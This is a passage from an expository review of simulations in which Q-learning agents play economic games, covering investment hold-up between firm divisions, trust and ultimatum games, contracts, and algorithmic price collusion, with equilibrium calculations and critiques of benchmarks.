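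Mitsch remarks that the starting level does not affect where investments end up. This is evidence against the learners getting stuck, but its strength depends on what the preliminary simulations varied. If they changed only the opening investments, the learners still began with empty Q-tables and a long phase of nearly random choices, which is when they would get stuck. Starting all Q-values at a high number would be a sharper test, because untried investments would then look attractive. Longer runs with slower cooling would help to show whether the learners ran out of time or stopped exploring too early.

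### A larger share for the supplier

Mitsch then varied the supplier's share to see whether headquarters could do better than the share of 0.1 that is best for rational divisions in a single round. For each discount factor, the comparison is with learners who divide the margin by the recommended share. Mitsch counts a share as better only if it raises the firm's profit by at least 1%, because with 10,000 runs even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. (The null hypothesis appears the wrong way round in print. The conclusions make sense only if it is reversed.)

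With equal costs, no share beat the recommended 0.5. Profits fell on either side of it, and they fell faster for patient learners.

With the most unequal costs, the recommended share of 0.1 was still best for learners with discount factors from 0 to 0.4, but a larger share was better for those with discount factors of 0.5 or more. Sixteen combinations of share and discount factor passed one statistical test and 14 passed another. Mitsch averages the shares in the successful combinations, giving more weight to those with larger gains, and gets 0.33. Mitsch therefore suggests a rule of thumb that gives the supplier one third of the bargaining power and the buyer two thirds.

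That average is not an optimum, and the simulations did not include a share of 0.33. A larger share could also pass the rule's test without any pair of divisions learning to cooperate, simply because patient learners do so badly at a share of 0.1. They earn the firm only 127.5 there, while rational divisions that play a single round with a share of 0.3 would earn it 129.4, which is 1.5% more.

Cooperation may also contribute, since patient divisions can sustain the first-best at a share of 0.3 but not at 0.1. But sustaining it with a grim trigger requires a discount factor of about 0.87, and the advantage of a larger share appears from a discount factor of 0.5. Partial cooperation might still be possible at these lower discount factors.

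Mitsch suggests the results may help explain why decentralized firms tend to give divisions equal bargaining power even when their costs differ. The simulations support this only loosely. They favor a more equal split than the theory recommends, but with a share of one third rather than one half.

### Volatile prices and other exploration rules

When raw material and product prices fluctuated with standard deviations of 5 or 10, the learners invested much as rational divisions would.

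The exploration rule mattered more. All three rules gave a similar pattern with equal costs, but Boltzmann learners earned the firm the most and epsilon-greedy learners the least. This is surprising if leftover exploration lowers profit, because only the epsilon-greedy learners are certain to stop exploring before measurement begins. They must have learned worse policies. One possible reason is that they choose investments completely at random for much of the learning phase, including ruinous ones near 50, so each division learns to respond to erratic behavior that its partner will have stopped by the time profits are measured.

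With unequal costs, patient learners did better under all three exploration rules when the supplier got more than the recommended share, and the advantage grew with the difference in costs. So the main finding about shares does not depend on Boltzmann exploration. Myopic learners with the upper confidence bound rule, however, did better when the supplier got less than the recommended share.

Mitsch also fixed the learning rate at 0.5, the number of learning rounds at 1,000, the step between stored investments at 5 and the initial Q-values at zero. Varying some of these settings would be the most likely way to distinguish between the explanations above. Mitsch writes that the learning rate changes only how fast the Q-values converge, but with two learners it may also change the values they converge to.

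## Simulations of investment with more players and in other games

In March 2023 Mitsch published a second study, in which the supplier sells its product to two buying divisions instead of one and negotiates with both at the same time. The supplier's investment lowers the cost of every unit it sells, while each buyer's investment raises the price of only that buyer's final product. The divisions are still fuzzy Q-learners, but each now reacts to three past investments, which requires 125 fuzzy rules instead of 25 and therefore 1,375 Q-values per division. Mitsch doubled the learning phase to 2,000 rounds, but this still allows only about 1.5 full updates per Q-value, compared with 3.6 in the two-division game.

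Mitsch set the supplier's cost parameter to 1 throughout. In the high-cost case, the buyers' parameters are 0.5 and every margin is split equally. In the low-cost case, the buyers' parameters are 0.222 and the supplier gets a quarter of each margin, which is the best share when rational divisions play a single round. The learners use Boltzmann exploration and prices are constant. Numbers in parentheses are standard deviations.

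| | Second-best | First-best | Myopic learners (δ = 0) | Patient learners (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High costs: investment of each division | 4 | 10 | 5.13 (0.44) | 10.02 (2.62) |
| High costs: firm's profit | 176 | 200 | 177.9 (2.12) | 189.8 (6.37) |
| Low costs: supplier's investment | 2.46 | 14.56 | 4.27 (0.50) | 6.82 (1.78) |
| Low costs: each buyer's investment | 16.65 | 32.79 | 18.41 (1.53) | 25.24 (5.02) |
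| Low costs: firm's profit | 226.6 | 291.2 | 233.7 (3.58) | 258.5 (11.5) |

The high-cost case is equivalent to the equal-cost game from the first study. The supplier's investment now pays off on two sets of sales but costs twice as much, so every investment benchmark stays the same and every profit benchmark doubles. Mitsch also doubled the supplier's exploration temperature, so the case mainly tests the effects of a larger table and a third learner. Neither worsened the results much. Patient divisions invested 10.02 on average, against 9.59 before. The firm still earned 189.8 rather than 200, again because investments varied.

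### "At least as well or better" than whom?

Mitsch concludes that the learners "perform at least as well or better" than fully rational players, using as a benchmark the second-best profit for divisions that can invest any amount. All four profits in the table exceed this benchmark, though the myopic learners with high costs exceed it by only 1%. In the first study, the patient learners with unequal costs earned less than this benchmark.

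The comparison changes if rational players must choose from the same menu as the learners, in steps of 5. The following figures are new calculations. With high costs, all three divisions would invest 5 and the firm would earn 183.3, more than the 177.9 it earns with myopic learners. With low costs, the single round has two equilibria. In one, the supplier invests nothing, each buyer invests 15 and the firm earns 202. In the other, the supplier invests 5, each buyer invests 20 and the firm earns 251. With myopic learners, the firm earns 233.7, which is between the two. As with two divisions, the right benchmark lies somewhere between the results for the menu and for the continuous game, so beating one of them by a few percent means little.

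Noise probably explains part of the myopic learners' extra investment, as it did with two divisions. In the quantal response equilibrium for the low-cost case at Mitsch's final temperatures, the supplier invests about 3.6 and each buyer about 17.2. These amounts lie between the second-best levels and the learners' investments.

In the repeated game with high costs, a grim trigger sustains first-best investment at discount factors of about 0.53 or higher, as with two divisions, so patient rational divisions could earn 200. The patient learners earned less than that, but 7.8% more than in the single-round equilibrium.

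With low costs, a grim trigger cannot sustain the first-best at any discount factor. The supplier would earn 52.8 a round in the first-best and 69.7 in the second-best, so reverting to the second-best would not punish it. A grim trigger could sustain an intermediate outcome, in which the divisions invest the patient learners' averages in every round, at discount factors of about 0.33 or higher. All three divisions would then earn more than in the second-best. The learners' failure to reach the first-best is therefore not evidence of bad learning in this case.

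### The buyers end up in the same place

The patient buyers here invest 25.24, close to the 26.94 that the patient buyer invested in the first study's lopsided case. That earlier investment was below the single-round benchmark of 33.33, but the benchmark here is only 16.65, so the patient buyers invest too much by that standard.

This fits the earlier suggestion that patient learners get stuck on whatever was profitable in the random early rounds. By the same calculation as for the first study, the investments that make a profit against random partners run from 0 to 25 for every division in the high-cost case. In the low-cost case, they run from 0 to 15 for the supplier and from 0 to 50 for a buyer. The midpoints of these ranges are 12.5, 7.5 and 25, and the learned averages are 10.02, 6.82 and 25.24, respectively.

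The middle of a range is a crude predictor, and it may fail if the starting Q-values change. But it correctly predicts the direction of the gap in both studies, whereas threats of punishment cannot explain why the buyer in the earlier study invested less than the second-best level.

### Shares of the margin with three divisions

Mitsch again varied the supplier's share. With high costs, the recommended share of one half was best, and at a share of 0.25 patient learners earned the firm less than myopic ones. With low costs, the recommended share of 0.25 was best up to a discount factor of 0.4. At higher discount factors a larger share did better, and the weighted average of the successful shares was 0.386. Mitsch turns this into a rule that gives the supplier one part and the buyer two, although 0.386 is closer to two parts for the supplier and three for the buyer.

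A larger share could also help rational players who are patient. At a share of 0.386, all three divisions earn more in the first-best than in the second-best, and a grim trigger sustains the first-best at discount factors of about 0.65 or higher. The learners' advantage starts earlier, so full cooperation cannot fully explain it.

When one buyer's costs were about twice the other's, the theoretically optimal shares gave the supplier 75% of one margin and 25% of the other. Patient learners did better with shares closer to equal, at 59% and 41% on average. When the buyers' costs differed only slightly, the theoretical shares worked best.

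### Investing in someone who may not pay it back

The trust game is close to the small investment game described earlier. A trustor has one unit of money and can keep it or give it to a trustee, in which case it triples. The trustee then either returns half, leaving both players with 1.5, or keeps all 3, leaving the trustor with nothing. When the game is played once, the trustor does not invest in the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

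In *Decoding trust*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had two Q-learners play this game for up to 100 million rounds, swapping roles each round. Each learner had one Q-table per role and remembered the last round's actions. The exploration rate fell to 1% and stayed there. When the learning rate was low and the discount factor high, investment with repayment made up more than 60% of play. Learners with a low discount factor or a high learning rate mostly did not invest.

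With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, trust first collapsed, as the equilibrium predicts. After about 100 rounds, trustees' estimates of the value of betrayal had fallen because nobody was investing. Trustees began to repay, trustors responded by investing, and each change reinforced the other. On average, the final Q-values led the trustee to repay in every situation and the trustor to invest after a repayment and refuse after a betrayal.

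This is nearly an equilibrium of the repeated game. Suppose the roles are fixed. A trustee who betrays gets 3 now and nothing in the next round, after which trust returns. A trustee who repays gets 1.5 now and 1.5 in the next round, worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.85 today. Betrayal yields slightly more, so one round of punishment is not quite enough to deter it, but two rounds would be more than enough. Since the Q-values are averages over 500 runs, individual pairs may well punish for longer.

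The same arithmetic sheds light on another result. Zheng and colleagues varied the fraction ω that a repaying trustee returns. Investment required ω to be at least 1 divided by the multiplication factor, so that the trustor does not lose money. Trust was high only for ω below about 0.5, and it vanished above about 0.8, whatever the factor. They take this to mean that trustworthiness rests on a fair division. But a trustee who repays keeps the share 1 − ω in each round, while one who betrays keeps everything once. Repaying therefore pays if

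$$\omega \le \frac{\delta}{1+\delta} \;\;\text{(one round of punishment)}, \qquad \omega \le \delta \;\;\text{(permanent punishment)}$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, these limits are 0.47 and 0.9, and neither depends on the multiplication factor. Patience alone, without any preference for fairness, could produce thresholds much like those in the simulations.

Later work studied larger groups of learners. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study that placed Q-learners with reputations on a grid. The Q-learners settled into a wider variety of stable strategies than players who imitate their neighbors, and group wealth could rise even when the temptation to betray was strong.

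### Even splits in the ultimatum game

*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the ultimatum game in a similar way. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of a pie, and the responder chooses one of the same three numbers as the lowest acceptable offer. The textbook prediction is that the proposer offers 0.3 and the responder accepts. Patient, slow learners mostly settled on the even split, and short-sighted ones on 0.3. Some of Roth and Erev's memoryless learners drifted the other way.

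The responder commits to a minimum before seeing the offer, so the learners never face a low offer and decide whether to refuse it. An even split with a minimum of 0.5 is a Nash equilibrium of a single round, and subgame perfection does not rule it out because the round has no later stage. The learners are therefore choosing between equilibria rather than departing from one, although a minimum of 0.5 is never better for the responder than 0.3 and is sometimes worse.

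In the simulations, the learners reached their choice in two phases. Over about the first 60,000 rounds, they dropped combinations that led to refusals. After that, whenever the responder in a pair that had settled on 0.3 tried a minimum of 0.5, either the proposer raised the offer and the pair kept the even split, or the deal kept failing until the responder lowered its minimum.

A simple calculation predicts when holding out is worthwhile. If the low offer is *l*, refusing once costs the responder *l*, and success brings an extra 0.5 − *l* in every later round. The responder breaks even if

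$$l = \frac{\delta\,(0.5-l)}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad l = \frac{\delta}{2}$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, the break-even offer is 0.45. Zheng and colleagues found that the even split made up nearly all of play when the low offer was 0.1 and about 80% when it was 0.25. At 0.45, the two outcomes were about equally common. With a low offer of 0.3, the formula gives a break-even discount factor of 0.6, and they report a case at 0.6 where the two outcomes were equally likely. These two matches are not proof, and learning rates also matter, but the learners seem to respond to roughly the same incentives as a patient rational responder.

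*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) adds a second Q-table for each player, for a fairness reward. These learners don't maximize money alone, so comparing them with an equilibrium based only on monetary payoffs would not tell us much.

### Contracts and quantities

In the hold-up game, the split of the proceeds is fixed and learners choose how much to invest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Dual Contract* (Qi, 2024), a Q-learning principal instead chooses what share *p* of a project's extra revenue to keep, and an agent then chooses effort *e* between 0 and 1, at a cost of *e*². The agent's best effort is (1 − *p*)/2, so the principal earns *p*(1 − *p*)/2 on top of a fixed 1. Backward induction gives a share of 0.5, effort of 0.25 and a profit of 1.125 for the principal.

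Qi's principals had a discount factor of 0.9 and remembered between one and four rounds. They settled on average shares between 0.505 and 0.52, with average effort of 0.25. These figures are close to the subgame-perfect equilibrium, but they are much weaker evidence for it than they appear. A principal who picked shares at random would also average 0.5, and an agent who replied optimally would average an effort of 0.25. The principal's profit would then average 1.0825, and Qi reports average profits of 1.081 to 1.082. These averages cover all rounds, including exploration, so they mostly describe random choice. The settled shares are more informative, but an average near 0.5 over many runs could also come from runs scattered between 0 and 1. Qi describes the agent as learning too, whereas the published code for the two-principal game calculates the agent's best effort exactly.

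In the second game, two principals compete for the effort of one agent, who prefers the project with the lower share. Each principal can win the agent over by undercutting the other, so the single-round equilibrium is at the bottom of the menu. The learners also settled there, on the lowest positive share, although they were patient and remembered the last round. Shares rose when Qi made the principals divide the revenue from both contracts equally. Qi calls this collusion, but when revenue is divided this way, neither principal gains from undercutting even in a single round, so cooperation isn't needed to explain the higher shares.

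Among the available simulations, those of quantity competition come closest to choosing capacity, and their results are mixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulation of two equal firms whose equilibrium quantity is 3 each. Independent Q-learners settled near it, as did two algorithms that were more elaborate. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) varies how different the firms are. Its algorithms competed harder when the firms were equal than when they were very unequal. Inequality changed total output more than the single-round equilibrium predicts, but changed profits less.

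### The games side by side

The last row is Banchio and Mantegazza's shared pool, the small public-good game mentioned earlier. "Patient" means a discount factor of 0.9.

| Game | Equilibrium of a single round | What the learners did | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two divisions, unequal costs: buyer's investment | 33.3 | Myopic 32.9, patient 26.9 | Patient learners below |
| Three divisions, high costs: investment | 4 | Myopic 5.1, patient 10.0 | Above, mostly for patient learners |
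| Three divisions, low costs: buyer's investment | 16.7 | Myopic 18.4, patient 25.2 | Above, mostly for patient learners |
| Trust game | No investment | Short-sighted: little investment; patient and slow-learning: mostly investment with repayment | Above for patient learners |
| Ultimatum game, low offer 0.3 | Offer of 0.3 | Short-sighted: 0.3; patient and slow-learning: mostly 0.5 | Above for patient learners |
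| Contract, one principal: share kept | 0.5 | 0.505 to 0.52 | None visible |
| Contract, two competing principals: share kept | Bottom of the menu | Lowest positive share | None |
| Quantities, two equal firms | 3 | Near 3 | Little or none |
| Shared pool, growth factor 1.8 | Contribute nothing | Contribute most of the time | Above |

In every study that compared the two, short-sighted learners stayed closer to the single-round equilibrium than patient ones. Patient learners do not always depart from it. The competing principals were patient and would both have gained from higher shares, but they still settled on the lowest. Departures can also go in either direction, since the buyer in the first row invested too little.

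The rows also differ greatly in how many rounds the agents play. Mitsch's three divisions play 2,100 rounds, while the learners in the trust and ultimatum games play up to 100 million. After 2,100 rounds, the ultimatum players would still have been making offers that their partners refused.

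## Simulations of pricing by Q-learning firms

Two competing firms earn more if both keep their prices high, but each can earn more still by undercutting the other. In a single round, both therefore charge the Nash price, which is below the monopoly price that would maximize their joint profit. The Nash price corresponds to second-best investment in Mitsch's game, and the monopoly price to first-best investment.

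In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated firms that choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. The learners generally produced less than in the single-round equilibrium, which raises the price, but usually more than would maximize their joint profit. Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion and saw it as an advantage of Q-learning that it could explain collusion even when firms cannot punish each other.

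Calvano and colleagues see that as a problem. Output fell even further when the learners had no memory and cared only about the current round. The single-round equilibrium is the only rational outcome for such learners, so they had probably just failed to find their best quantity. Later simulations of quantity competition, including those by Martin and colleagues, gave the mixed results described earlier.

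High prices can therefore come from a clever strategy or from poor learning. Calvano and colleagues designed their 2020 simulations to tell these apart.

### Fifteen prices and a long education

Their two firms sell similar but not identical products and set prices at the same time in every round. Firm *i* sells the quantity

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

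*p* is a product's price and *a* is its quality. The parameter μ measures how different the products are, and *a*<sub>0</sub> measures how attractive it is to buy neither. In the main version, each unit costs 1 to make, both products have quality 2, *a*<sub>0</sub> is 0 and μ is ¼. The formula then gives the following figures, where *q* is the share of customers who buy from each firm.

| Both firms charge | Share of customers per firm | Profit per firm |
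|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (Nash price) | 47% | 0.223 |
| 1.78 | 42% | 0.322 |
| 1.92 (monopoly price) | 36% | 0.337 |

A firm that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.62 while its rival stays put earns 0.354 and leaves the rival with 0.238.

The firms choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. They remember both prices from the previous round and have a discount factor of 0.95. Each Q-value starts at what the firm would earn by charging that price forever against a rival who picks prices at random, whereas Mitsch's learners start from zero.

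Calvano and colleagues tried 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25, each with 100 values of a parameter β. In round *t* a firm picks a random price with probability *e*<sup>−β*t*</sup>, so a larger β ends exploration sooner. For most of their analysis they set the learning rate to 0.15 and β to 0.000004. A firm then picks a random price 50% of the time after about 173,000 rounds and 2% of the time after a million, and random choices alone visit each of the 3,375 cells about 20 times. After as many rounds as Mitsch's runs last, these firms would still be choosing at random more than 99% of the time.

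Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. A session ended when neither firm's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row, or after a billion rounds. Nearly all sessions settled, after between 400,000 and several million rounds.

### How high the prices go

They measure the outcome by the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

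where π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning, π<sup>N</sup> the profit at the Nash price and π<sup>M</sup> the profit at the monopoly price. The profit gain was between 70% and 90% at every combination of settings, and 85% in the main version. Prices were almost always above the Nash price but rarely as high as the monopoly price.

The profit gain makes the firms look somewhat closer to monopoly than their prices do. If both charge 1.78, the price is two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, but the profit gain is 87%, because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price.

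In 28% of sessions, both firms ended up charging the same price every round. In another 37%, each firm's price was constant but the two prices differed. The rest ended in repeating cycles, mostly of two rounds, possibly because the firms were alternating around a price that was not among those they could choose.

Here is how the profit gain changed when Calvano and colleagues altered one feature at a time.

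| Change to the main version | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Three firms, with more exploration | about 75% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Large random shifts in demand | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves the market at random | below 60% |
| 100 prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Identical products | above 77% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

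The drop with more firms is partly a learning problem. A third firm enlarges each Q-table from 3,375 to 50,625 cells, and a fourth enlarges it to 759,375, so each cell gets far fewer visits unless exploration lasts longer.

With unequal costs, the less efficient firm received a disproportionate share of the gain. Joint profit would be highest if the more efficient firm took over much of the market, but the less efficient firm could then earn less than it does at the Nash prices. Mitsch's lopsided case is similar, since first-best investment leaves the supplier with no profit. The pricing learners ended at prices that gave less than the maximum joint profit but that the less efficient firm had a reason to accept.

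The starting Q-values mattered a little. In one variant, Calvano and colleagues set them all high and turned off random exploration, so the firms tried each price because untried prices still had high Q-values. These firms colluded almost perfectly. Giving Mitsch's patient learners the same start, to test whether they got stuck early, therefore might not push them back toward the single-round equilibrium.

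### Patience and memory

If high prices depend on the threat of a price war, they should disappear when the firms stop caring about the future. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, they mostly did. The profit gain fell smoothly as the discount factor was lowered, reaching 16% at 0.35, then rose slightly near zero. A gain of 16% is close to competitive because the firms cannot choose the exact Nash price, and two firms that charge the next price above it have a profit gain of 12%.

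Grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price at any discount factor above about 0.4, but as the discount factor decreased, the Q-learning firms' profits began to fall well before it reached that level. Moderately patient learners therefore charged lower prices than rational firms could have sustained.

Firms without memory also earned only slightly more than the coarse menu of prices would explain. So these learners came close to the single-round equilibrium in the cases where it is the only rational outcome. This is the main difference from Waltman and Kaymak's results, and the best reason to think that the high prices of patient firms with memory are not just a mistake.

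All these prices exceed the stage-game equilibrium price. They can still be consistent with subgame perfection, because at a discount factor of 0.95 the monopoly price is also a subgame-perfect outcome of the repeated game. Whether the firms' strategies are subgame-perfect depends on how they would respond to a price cut. About half of the main sessions passed Calvano and colleagues' check for Nash equilibrium, and very few passed their check for subgame perfection.

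### A forced price cut

Each firm's learned strategy is stored in a table, so an experimenter can see what the firm would do in situations that never arise. Calvano and colleagues let two firms settle on their strategies, then forced one to undercut the other for one round at the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. The rival kept following its learned strategy, and the undercutting firm returned to its own from the next round on.

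Among pairs of firms that had settled on a common price, the most frequent price was 1.78. When one firm in these pairs was forced to cut its price, its rival responded by lowering its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the cut. In the same round, the firm that had been forced to cut set a price just above 1.54, raising its price if the cut had been large and lowering it further if the cut had been small. Prices then climbed back, in most cases reaching the old level after five to seven rounds.

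The demand formula shows why this deters undercutting. The cheating firm gains about 0.03 from the cut, a tenth of a normal round's profit. It loses about 0.07 in a round in which both firms charge 1.54, or 0.067 when discounted back to the round of the cut. The first round of the price war alone therefore costs it about twice what the cut earned. Over the whole episode, the cheating firm lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profits, or 0.6 to 0.8 of a normal round's profit. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

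Calvano and colleagues give several reasons for reading this as reward and punishment. First, prices overshoot after small cuts. A system that simply drifts back to its resting point would not first move further away from it, but a firm punishing a small cut has to do so. Second, when the cheating firm regains control, it lowers its price again even though its rival's last price is still high, which makes sense only if its Q-values already reflect the coming price war. Third, harsher responses went with higher profits across the different settings, with a correlation of 0.76.

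The learners never adopted grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues give the same explanation as Meylahn and Schäfer do for the prisoner's dilemma, that accidental price cuts would trap an unforgiving pair in punishment. In 92% of sessions, the strategies led back to the usual prices from all 225 situations. Among textbook strategies, the learners' punishment most resembles the economist Dilip Abreu's "stick-and-carrot" strategy, a short, harsh punishment followed by cooperation, but it is milder and ends gradually.

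The firms learn slowly. With mid-range learning settings, sessions took 850,000 rounds on average, which is about 19 months if firms change prices every minute, although profits start to rise long before that. *Artificial Collusion*, a later article in *Management Science*, disputes that these simulations show the kind of autonomous collusion that should worry regulators, partly because Q-learners take too long to reach collusive equilibria for the result to matter to a firm.

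### Firms that take turns

The firms in Calvano and colleagues' simulations choose simultaneously, as Mitsch's divisions do. A market in which firms take turns is closer to the multi-stage games for which Selten devised subgame perfection. Timo Klein, who simulated such a market, argues that it is also more realistic, because competing programs are unlikely to update their prices at exactly the same time. Calvano and colleagues object that taking turns commits each firm to a price for two rounds, although software can change prices very quickly, and that this commitment may itself make coordination easier.

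The standard analysis of firms that take turns setting prices is Maskin and Tirole (1988), *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*. Two firms sell identical products, and one sets its price in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, and the firms share the market if their prices are equal. A firm may base its price only on things that affect its current payoff, which here means its rival's current price. A Markov-perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in strategies of this kind.

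This restriction rules out grim trigger, since a firm cannot punish its rival for a price that is no longer in force. A firm can still respond to a low price that is in force, because that price will last for the rest of the round. Firms that choose simultaneously have no current price to respond to, so under the same restriction they could only repeat the single-round equilibrium.

Maskin and Tirole give two examples with seven possible prices. Demand is 1 − *p* and production is free, so the monopoly price is ½. Both examples are Markov-perfect equilibria if the discount factor is close to 1.

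| Rival's current price | Reply in the fixed-price equilibrium | Reply in the price-cycle equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/6 | 1/6 or 1/2, at random | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 5/6, at random |

In the middle column, ½ is a focal price, which both firms keep charging once they have reached it. Each firm then earns 0.125 a round, worth 2.5 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. A firm that undercuts to ⅓ wins the whole market and earns 0.222. Its rival then cuts to ⅙ and takes all the customers, and the firm's best response is to return to ½, which means another round without sales. Its discounted total is 2.37, so undercutting is less profitable than staying at ½.

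In the right-hand column, the firms undercut each other step by step until the price is zero. One firm then has to raise its price, which loses it a round of sales and lets the other undercut from a high price. Each would rather the other go first, so both randomize. At a discount factor of 0.95, a firm facing a price of zero raises its own with probability 74%. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who described it in 1925.

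Maskin and Tirole also worked out which outcomes are possible when the available prices are closely spaced and firms are very patient. A focal price must yield at least four sevenths of the monopoly profit if it is below the monopoly price, and at least two thirds if it is above. With demand of 1 − *p*, the focal price can be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.79. In a price cycle where both firms use the same strategy, average joint profit is at least half of the monopoly level.

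So in this game no Markov-perfect equilibrium has firms selling at cost, even though selling at cost is the equilibrium when identical firms set prices simultaneously and only once. Patient learners that settled on a price of zero would be departing from the rational prediction.

### Q-learners that take turns

Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, a working paper revised in 2020 and published in 2021, put Q-learners into Maskin and Tirole's game. A learner's situation is its rival's current price, so with seven prices the table has only 49 cells. Because a price stays in force for two rounds, the update counts the profit from both:

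$$Q(p,s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(p,s) + \alpha\left[\pi_t + \delta\,\pi_{t+1} + \delta^2 \max_{p'} Q(p',s')\right]$$

Klein set the learning rate to 0.3 and the discount factor to 0.95. In the main runs, the firms played 500,000 rounds, and the exploration rate fell from 100% at the start to 0.1% halfway through.

Klein's benchmark, which is stricter than a price of zero, approximates the most competitive price cycle that Maskin and Tirole found. Customers pay the lower of the two prices, which goes through ½, ⅓, ⅙ and 0, then stays at 0 for another round while one firm raises its price back to ⅔. Joint profits over these five rounds are 0.25, 0.222, 0.139, 0 and 0, an average of 0.0611 per firm per round, compared with 0.125 if both firms always charge the monopoly price.

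Average profits ended between these two levels. In 667 of 1,000 runs, the firms' strategies were best replies to each other. The price was constant in all of these runs, and it was the monopoly price in 241 of them. Most of the remaining 333 runs ended in cycles of falling prices and sudden increases.

Klein repeated the forced price cut on the 241 monopoly-price runs. A price war followed, the cheating firm lost more than it had gained, and the old price returned within a few rounds. In each run the price jumped back all at once, but the round in which it did so varied, so the recovery looks gradual when averaged over runs.

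When the firms could choose from 25 prices instead of seven, almost no run ended in a Nash equilibrium, although average profits stayed above the benchmark for the most competitive cycle. Prices moved in cycles in which the same firm always made the costly jump to a higher price. Its rival was playing a best reply and earned about as much as it would under shared monopoly, or even more. The firm that kept raising the price could have done better with another strategy, so in this case the high prices did rest partly on a mistake, which benefited its rival.

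Klein puts part of the difficulty down to randomization. A Q-learner that has stopped exploring charges one definite price in each situation, while the equilibria in the table above require firms to randomize. But Maskin and Tirole also describe a simpler equilibrium without any randomizing. On both of Klein's larger menus, of 13 and 25 prices, it amounts to the following rule:

- If the rival charges more than 1/12 but less than ½, charge 1/12.
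- Otherwise, charge ½.

A new calculation confirms that this rule is Markov-perfect on both menus at a discount factor of 0.95. The rule keeps both firms at the monopoly price, and after any small cut, prices fall to 1/12 for two rounds. It fits easily into a Q-table. Rational firms on these menus could therefore earn more than Klein's learners did. The learners' profits lie between those of the most competitive and the most profitable rational outcomes.

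As expected, the firms consistently settled on a static Nash outcome when discount factors were low, and profits rose with the discount factor until it came very close to 1. At that point, learning broke down. Letting each firm also remember its own last price raised profits moderately, but the firms took longer to learn and had more trouble reaching a Nash equilibrium.

### When costs fluctuate

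A rival may lower its price to undercut a firm or because costs have changed. Ballestero (2021), in *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, added changing costs to Klein's model, with 13 prices, 500,000 rounds and 300 runs for each setting.

With constant costs, the results resembled Klein's. When production was free, 56 of the 300 runs settled on a fixed price, usually somewhat below the monopoly price, and the others kept changing prices. When each unit cost 0.6, 225 runs settled on a fixed price. Ballestero attributes the increase to higher costs leaving fewer profitable prices to coordinate on.

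In the main experiment, the cost in each round was randomly either zero or some higher amount, independently of earlier rounds. Both firms observed the current cost before choosing. Ballestero tried 20 combinations of the higher cost and its probability. In all of them, prices cycled, and the average price was between the competitive and monopoly levels. For example, when the cost was 0 or 0.3 with equal probability, the average price was 0.44, compared with a competitive price of 0.17 and a monopoly price of 0.59. Joint profit was 0.15 per round, compared with 0.01 under competition and 0.19 under monopoly.

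Ballestero's competitive benchmark, the lowest price on the menu that covers the cost, is easier to beat than Klein's, but some of the results would beat Klein's too. In Klein's benchmark, the most competitive price cycle, two firms with 13 prices and no costs would together earn about 0.14 a round. Ballestero's learners earned 0.20 when the cost was 0 in nine rounds out of ten and the cost was 0.15 in the tenth, and costs can only lower the benchmark.

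It is less clear that the threat of retaliation keeps these prices high. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.55 reduced joint profit only from 0.15 to 0.13 when the cost was 0 or 0.3 with equal probability. Ballestero considers this consistent with theory because profit moved in the predicted direction. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the profit gain fell by about four fifths when the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35. Price cycles that persist when firms are much less patient may result more from alternating moves or incomplete learning than from the threat of retaliation. Adding a third firm reduced joint profit more than lowering the discount factor did, to 0.12.

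## How the learning rule changes the prices reached

The prices rational firms would charge depend on costs, demand and patience, not on the software that sets them. If researchers change only the learning rule and prices change, the rule must have caused the difference. When the game has a single equilibrium, at most one of the resulting prices can be the equilibrium price.

### Learning from prices not charged

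The Q-learners described so far revise their estimate only for the action they took. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared this rule with one that revises the estimates for all prices. After each round, a firm using the second rule looks at its rival's price and calculates what each of its other possible prices would have earned, so it has to know how customers respond to prices.

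In the main game, two firms sell identical products that cost 2 to make. The cheaper firm gets all the customers, firms with equal prices share them, and nobody buys above 10. The firms have no memory and care only about the current round, so they cannot deter each other with threats. In equilibrium, both charge 2.03 or both charge 2.13, while the monopoly price is 10. Firms that updated their estimates for every price settled on 2.13 in all 100 runs, after about 105 rounds. Firms that updated only the estimate for the price they had charged ended at a median of 8.34 and never below 5.06.

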